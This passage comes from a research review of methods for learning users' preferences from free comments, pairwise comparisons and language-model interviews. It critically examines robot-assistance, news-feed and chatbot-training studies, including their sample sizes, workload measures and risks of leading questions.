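The studies didn't measure mental effort. The survey asked how quickly the robot adapted, whether people noticed it learning, and how its learning affected their experience and their trust in it. The 23.9% higher score therefore reflects how impressed people were by the robot's learning rather than how easy they found it to teach. The closest measure of ease was convenience, on which comparisons did slightly better. Choosing between two options may take less thought than deciding what is wrong and putting it into words, even if choosing takes longer.

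Twenty comments are also too few to show whether comment quality falls late in a session, as the quality of free text did in the study by Shahriari and colleagues.

The comparisons were at a disadvantage because the system chose the pairs at random. The third study used comments in both conditions, so none of the studies tested comments against well-chosen comparisons. Everyone in the second study had also taken part in the first, so they had practised giving comments but not making comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

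The participants were also unusually well prepared. They rated their experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5 on average. The instructions told them what the robot should do and gave examples of suitable comments, such as "move faster" and "avoid the pan better". These examples covered all three features that the system had learned language for: speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. The system could have made little use of comments about anything else, such as the noise of the motor. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the system is limited to objects it saw in training, and that everyday remarks such as "Be careful around that stove" don't state a clear change. People without such guidance would probably give less useful comments, or would have to learn which comments the system can interpret.

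Before the studies began, the researchers also had to collect 321 robot trajectories and 496 sentences to teach the system what the sentences meant. A program measured the three features and matched them with sentences, many of them written by a language model, so the researchers didn't have to describe every pair by hand. But someone still had to choose the features, write the first sentences and record the trajectories. The ten people in the second study made 200 comments in total, fewer than the 321 trajectories the researchers had recorded in advance.

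Whether that preparation is worthwhile depends on how many people use the system. If a comparison takes 30 seconds, a comment saves 3.4 seconds, or just over a minute per person across 20 queries. If recording each movement took one minute, about 280 people would have to use the system to save as much time as the recording took. That number would be lower if people needed fewer comments than comparisons, as their ratings of the learned movements suggest, and higher if each new kitchen, with its own objects, needed a new set of recordings.

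## Language models that interpret comments or ask the questions

Hirota and colleagues had to teach their system what each kind of comment meant. Large language models can already interpret phrases like "too fast" and "not so close", so they can turn a remark about almost anything into a rule. They can also ask questions when people don't know what to say. Either way, the model may infer a preference that the person doesn't have.

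### From a remark to a robot's rules

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) worked with ten adults who were partly or completely paralysed by conditions such as stroke or spinal cord injury. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching objects in a kitchen and bringing them to a user. The researchers wanted to learn how fast each participant would like the robot to move, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stay.

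The paper gives the example of someone who dislikes having the robot on their left side because it makes them feel unsafe. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the remark along with the person's medical background, a list of the phases of the task and the allowed settings. The system then takes four steps:

1. The model sorts the remark into the categories of the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a standard that therapists use to describe patients' abilities and needs. This one goes under the person's values and beliefs.
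2. It writes an if-then preference with a reason. In the paper's example, the robot keeps a medium distance by default but a large one when it approaches the user's side, because the user was uncomfortable with it in their personal space.
3. It turns the preferences into a decision tree for each setting. The tree for distance could ask whether the robot is approaching the user's side, with "large" under yes and "medium" under no.
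4. The system repeats all this ten times, and a second language model, GPT-5.1, scores the structure of each result. Every question in a tree must test one observable thing and have separate yes and no branches, and every path must end in an allowed setting. The system keeps the set of trees with the best score, or calls in a human if none is perfect.

The researchers added the clinical step because turning remarks directly into trees caused severe logical errors in pilot tests. They didn't formally test the system without this step.

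The structural check can't catch a misreading. For example, a rule about the user's side is broader than a complaint about the left side, but both produce equally well-structured trees, and GPT-5.1 is instructed to ignore the clinical reasoning.

### How much work the comments took

Each person used three methods, in varying order:

| Method | What people did | Average time |
|---|---|---:|
| Questionnaire | Chose settings for seven parts of the task | 4 min 10 s |
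| Free comments | Watched the task in phases and spoke or typed their reactions | 6 min 16 s |
| Pairwise comparisons | Chose between two versions of the robot's behaviour | Stopped at 30 min |

People completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons before the researchers stopped them. At that pace, all 153 would have taken about 112 minutes. The comments averaged 73 words and ranged from 4 to 226.

People rated commenting as less work than making comparisons on every NASA-TLX scale in the study. They also found it less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire and felt they had done better at it, but their average effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute the higher averages to one person who was exhausted from doing the comparisons immediately before. Without that person, both averages fall below the questionnaire's. The explanation is plausible,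 but in a group of ten, leaving out one person after seeing the results can reverse almost any small difference.

According to the abstract, comments "significantly" reduce workload, but the results section reports no significance test for this. Half an hour of comparisons is probably more tiring than six minutes of comments. But this is weak evidence about comparisons as a format, because few systems would ask for every possible pair. People could have answered eight or nine comparisons in the time they took to comment. In the chatbot study by Pădurean and colleagues, as few as five comparisons led to much better dinner suggestions.

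The researchers asked about every pair because people's preferences can be circular. Their example is someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a fast, silent robot because it might startle them. This example shows that speed and silence interact, not that the preferences are circular, and a system could handle it by giving each combination its own score. The researchers also argue that even well-chosen comparisons demand too much from people with severe motor impairments, but they didn't test anyone with such impairments.

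The questionnaire is the stronger competitor to comments because it took a third less time. Shankar and colleagues object that someone has to write a new questionnaire for every new robot or situation. But their system also needs a list of task phases and allowed settings, which is most of what a questionnaire contains. Comments have a clearer advantage when someone wants an exception that the questionnaire's author didn't foresee.

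### Whether the rules were right

Three occupational therapists checked the model's reasoning and the final rules for all ten people. The researchers report that the therapists found the rules safe and faithful to what people had said. The three therapists' ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale for 93.3% of the items about reasoning and 90.0% of those about the rules. These percentages measure agreement among the therapists, so they don't show whether the ratings were high.

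Two other experts traced 42 preferences from the second step into the decision trees and found all 42 there. When the researchers damaged trees to make 360 faulty sets, GPT-5.1 scored the faults with 97% accuracy.

The participants approved of the settings and were willing to use the robot. They reviewed rules drawn from their own comments, but didn't see a robot follow them or compare them with rules from another method. The researchers say they couldn't compare the behaviours because the pairwise comparisons were unfinished and the questionnaire produced fixed settings for each situation instead of general rules. Participants could still have watched a robot follow their questionnaire answers and then their comments, and said which they preferred. The study therefore shows that comments can produce acceptable rules with little work, but not that these rules are better than the settings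 from a four-minute questionnaire.

The therapists criticised the system for not anticipating needs. They wanted it, for example, to adjust a setting on the basis of a diagnosis before the person had mentioned it. Such a cautious default might be safer, but if the system recorded it as the person's preference, it would attribute to them something they never said. A system could avoid this by labelling such settings as precautions and asking the person about them.

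### Interviews by a language model

Shankar's participants had just watched a robot, so they had something to react to. People who have to describe their preferences from scratch often leave out a lot. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people instead. Before each question, they gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far. They told it to write the question that would reveal the most beyond what it had already asked, keep the question small and avoid jargon. For the interviews about news, they also told it to cover many topics and not to assume that any answer was complete.

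The researchers recruited 388 people and gave each of them one topic and one method. The topics were which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like.

| Method | What the person did in up to five minutes |
|---|---|
| Written description | Wrote a paragraph about their preferences |
| Real examples (news only) | Said whether they would read existing articles |
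| Invented examples | Judged cases that GPT-4 made up, such as an article on fusion cooking |
| Yes/no questions | Answered questions such as whether they enjoy articles about health |
| Open questions | Answered questions such as what their hobbies are and why they enjoy them |

Afterwards, participants judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said. If GPT-4 gave an 80% chance that someone would read an article, it scored 0.8 when they said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The main measure was how much this score improved over the five minutes compared with guessing without any information, which favored methods that worked quickly.

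In the version that Li and colleagues published in 2025, open questions did better than both written descriptions and real examples for news, and better than written descriptions for email addresses. For the moral questions, they did about as well as descriptions. The news result is more convincing than the email result because, for email addresses, written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information. Only the invented examples did significantly better than no information there.

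After five minutes, the interviews' lead over the other methods was smaller and not always significant. The researchers conclude that interviews reach a good result sooner and then level off, so more questions after that point may not be worthwhile.

People also rated how mentally demanding their method was on a scale of 1 to 7. They generally found the interviews less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. Open questions led to the best predictions on news but weren't among the easiest to answer. Different people rated each method, so some of the differences may come from the people rather than the methods.

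### What people say and what they mean

People who wrote descriptions thought they had covered more than they had. For news, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. For the moral questions, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Some descriptions were also wrong. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

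Short answers can also mislead a model. An interviewer asked someone whether an email address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, and they said no but later accepted an address that had one. The two answers are consistent if the person meant that the full stop is optional, though Li and colleagues call the first one noisy. From that answer, the newer GPT-4o predicted that the person would reject the address, while GPT-4 correctly predicted that they would accept it. Asking whether an address *may*, *must* or *must not* contain a full stop would have removed the ambiguity.

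A model that asks the questions can also stay on one topic for too long. Mixtral, an open model that did about as well as GPT-4 overall, learned from one person's first answer that they loved post-apocalyptic fiction. It was still asking about the subject more than ten questions later, when the person asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral then asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies. None of these questions was hard, but the person spent most of their effort on answers that gave the model no information about their other interests.

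### Interviews that calculate what to ask

Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to be informative, while later systems calculate how informative a question would be. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) combine a language model with the kind of querying loop described earlier. The language model lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them by likely importance. A separate program estimates the weights a person gives these features and picks the comparison with the highest information gain. Each comparison is between two options with two features each, so ten features give 45 options and 990 possible pairs. The language model turns the chosen pair into a question and writes an example article for each option.

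About 40 people tried each method for five minutes, then chose between real news articles in 15 pairs. Comparisons picked by information gain led to better predictions than comparisons picked by the language model. Given the same answers, the program with explicit weights also predicted people's choices better than the language model did. But open questions drew out far more information than comparisons, regardless of how the system picked the comparisons. The complete system's reported advantage over language models alone therefore seems to come in large part from how it used the answers.

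*BED-LLM* (2025) applies information gain to free conversation, where nobody has listed the features in advance. In a test on film tastes, it produced better recommendations than a model that was only told to ask good questions. It also did better than choosing the question with the least predictable answer, which can favour vague questions because their answers are hard to predict too. The 200 users were profiles played by a language model. The benefit was clearest when the interviewer and the user were different kinds of model, which is mildly encouraging for human users, since they differ from any model.

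Simulated users aren't always a good substitute for people. When Li and colleagues repeated their study with simulated users, the methods that did well for news and email addresses were generally the ones that had done well with real people, but this wasn't true for the moral questions.

Even an informative question may be useless if the answer can't change what the system does. Suppose a kitchen assistant estimates a 60% chance that someone wants cheese on their pasta and a 50% chance that they like blue plates, but the cupboard has only white plates. The question about plates would yield slightly more information, 1 bit against 0.97, but only the question about cheese can improve the meal. Value of information measures this improvement. If a meal the person likes is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, asking about cheese raises the expected value from 0.6 to 1, while asking about plates leaves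 it at 0.6.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases its questions on this idea. One version of its prompt gives the language model several complete profiles of what the user might want, each with a probability. Another lists individual preferences with separate probabilities, to show which ones are still uncertain.

*When to Ask a Question* (2026) also accounts for the user's effort. In its model, the assistant asks about some features of a task and guesses the rest. If each question lowers the user's utility by 0.2, each wrong guess lowers it by 1, and the features are unrelated, the assistant should ask only about features that it has more than a 20% chance of guessing wrongly. The model assumes that an answer settles a feature for good, which wasn't true of the person who wanted only .com and co.uk.

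### Interviews about a social media feed

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) also studied real people in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, testing whether an interview improves on careful instructions. They recruited 400 people, who each wrote a description of a feed they would like to read. A language model then interviewed half of them. The other half wrote a second description, with instructions to consider the topics the interviewer asked about, such as the feed's purpose and what to leave out.

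The interview moved from purpose to topics to the qualities of a good post. After each answer, people marked the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. One person had asked for news about "my community", and when the interviewer asked which region that meant, they said northeast Ohio. Another had asked for sports news and injury reports without naming a sport. Their first feed was mostly about soccer, but they wanted American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

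The system used a set of 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky to build two feeds for each person, one based on the first description and one based on the interview or second description. People rated the top 20 posts in each feed and said which feed they preferred.

| | Interview | Second description |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the feed from the first description | 29% | 28% |

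The interview produced more feeds that people preferred to their first one, but the share of people who preferred the first feed hardly changed. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%. In the feeds from their first description, they liked 50% and disliked 28%. The interview feeds therefore had about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post in every 20.

Interviewed people also rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that these people had become more demanding by thinking about what they wanted. If so, an interview can change preferences as well as record them. Li and colleagues found no such shift when they compared interviewed people's test answers with those of people who had written descriptions.

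The interview took longer than writing a second description but didn't require more mental effort. Ratings of mental demand and effort were almost the same in both groups, and each group had around 200 people, so a large difference would probably have shown. The interviewed group reported less frustration (3.4 against 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 20) and less time pressure (2.8 against 3.9). They also felt more successful (17.1 against 15.1). People who wrote a second description said they struggled to think of what to write.

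Many who preferred their first feed complained that the interview had made the new one too narrow or repetitive. One person wanted posts about Star Wars but got some unrelated ones. The set contained too few posts that met all of the person's wishes, so minor preferences diluted the main one. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the system warn people when their wishes leave too little to choose from.

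A longer interview wouldn't necessarily help a model predict what people do. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a study of 46 people, concludes that interviews reveal their traits but not the rules they use to make decisions. The test used moral and other value-laden dilemmas, so the conclusion may not apply to everyday choices such as what to read or how close a robot should come.

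### Leading questions and invented preferences

Examples make a question easier to answer, but they can also suggest preferences that people didn't already have. In the feed interviews, one question was whether there was anything to avoid, with sensational claims, clickbait and political rants given as examples. Few people would object to avoiding those, even if they had never minded them. In one case, a two-sentence request for reliable, unbiased news became a page of rules that penalised excessive emojis and long strings of statistics. The person could correct the page before the system used it, but reading it closely takes effort.

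Wording also matters. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), most people found survey questions clearer after a language model had revised them, though a few still objected to loaded terms such as "in-depth".

Instructions can help keep a language model that interviews users from inventing preferences. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), one of the systems tested must record what the user said as evidence for each preference, and leave out any preference the conversation doesn't support and any question on which the user had no strong view. The user can then check each preference against their own words, though the model may still misread the evidence.

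A more direct check is to show people what the system has inferred. *From Weights to Words*, by Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), does this after each choice. A language model first writes reasons for choosing various options and condenses them into a short list of named dimensions, such as how emotional a film is. The system then scores each option on each dimension. Someone who picks *The Color Purple* over the spoof *Meet the Spartans* might see a statement that they love highly emotional films. In one version they keep or remove the statement, and in the other they can change "love" to "like", "indifferent" or something more negative.

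The system averages these responses and uses them to adjust the weights it learns from the choices. Suppose it shows the statement about emotional films after four choices, with a strength of 2 each time. If the person keeps the statement three times and removes it once, the average is 1.5, and training pulls the weight for emotion towards a rescaled version of that average. One careless removal therefore weakens the preference but doesn't erase it.

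Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Focusing on the named dimensions made predictions of people's later choices more accurate, and people's edits could improve them further. People also preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes. A designer would still have to weigh these benefits against the effort of reading several statements after every choice.

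The check may be less useful for chatbots. Ten named dimensions captured roughly 14% to 17% of the variation among the dilemmas or films, but 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among chatbot replies. Much of the remaining variation may not matter to anyone, but if some of it does, people can't correct the system's inferences about it, because no named dimension describes it.

Confirmation also depends on people being willing to disagree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Suppose a system shows people 100 rules, 80 of which are right, and they confirm all 80. If they also confirm one in ten of the wrong rules, 2 of the 82 confirmed rules are wrong. If they are tired and confirm half of the wrong rules, 10 of the 90 confirmed rules are wrong, and the system treats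 those ten as checked. When people instead choose between two versions of a rule, such as "keep away from my left side" and "keep away from both sides", there is no single proposal to agree with automatically.

### Training chatbots on written comments

The systems described so far use comments to serve one person, but developers can also use comments to train the chatbot itself. In 2022, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues proposed having a language model revise its answer in response to a person's comment, then training it to write the revised version in the first place.

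*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on requests, replies and the comments those replies received, without a revision step. The model learns which kinds of reply receive which kinds of comment. To get a good reply, the developer gives the model a request together with a favourable comment, and the model writes a reply to fit both. The new replies then receive comments, which correct the model when a reply meant to be excellent is poor. Unlike a score, a comment such as "accurate but too long" identifies both the reply's merit and its fault.

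Comments can also train the models that judge replies. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses comparisons of two replies, each with a one- or two-sentence reason written by a person. The paper argues that such reasons are the easiest written feedback to collect, because annotators already have to work out why one reply is better. That is partly true, but people can recognise the better reply without being able to say why, and writing the reason also takes time.

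Much of this research replaces the human commentator with a model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a small language model learned to write 1,000-word stories using comments and scores from a larger model, Claude Opus 4.1. When the larger model graded the same story repeatedly, its scores typically varied by four or five points out of 100. A person would probably tire before writing detailed criticism of hundreds of stories, so the experiment is better evidence of how a model can learn from plentiful comments than of how many comments people could supply.

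In *LILO* (2025), a language model reads criticism of a few article summaries and infers which summary the critic would prefer in each pair. One round of criticism of four summaries can therefore yield six comparisons. In the experiment, this worked about as well as methods given the critic's true scores. But the critic was another language model, instructed to stick to those scores, and the model that inferred the comparisons also saw a reference summary. If a human critic mentioned only the worst fault, the model would have to guess more of the six comparisons, much as Llama 3 had to guess when it tried to expand a bare "no" in the study by Shahriari and colleagues.

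Some comments require no extra work. Li and colleagues cite research that found explicit feedback in as many as 30% of ordinary chatbot conversations. In about 35% of those cases, the user rephrased their request, presumably because the chatbot had misunderstood it. A rephrased request shows what the person wanted, but the chatbot has to infer what was wrong with its first reply.
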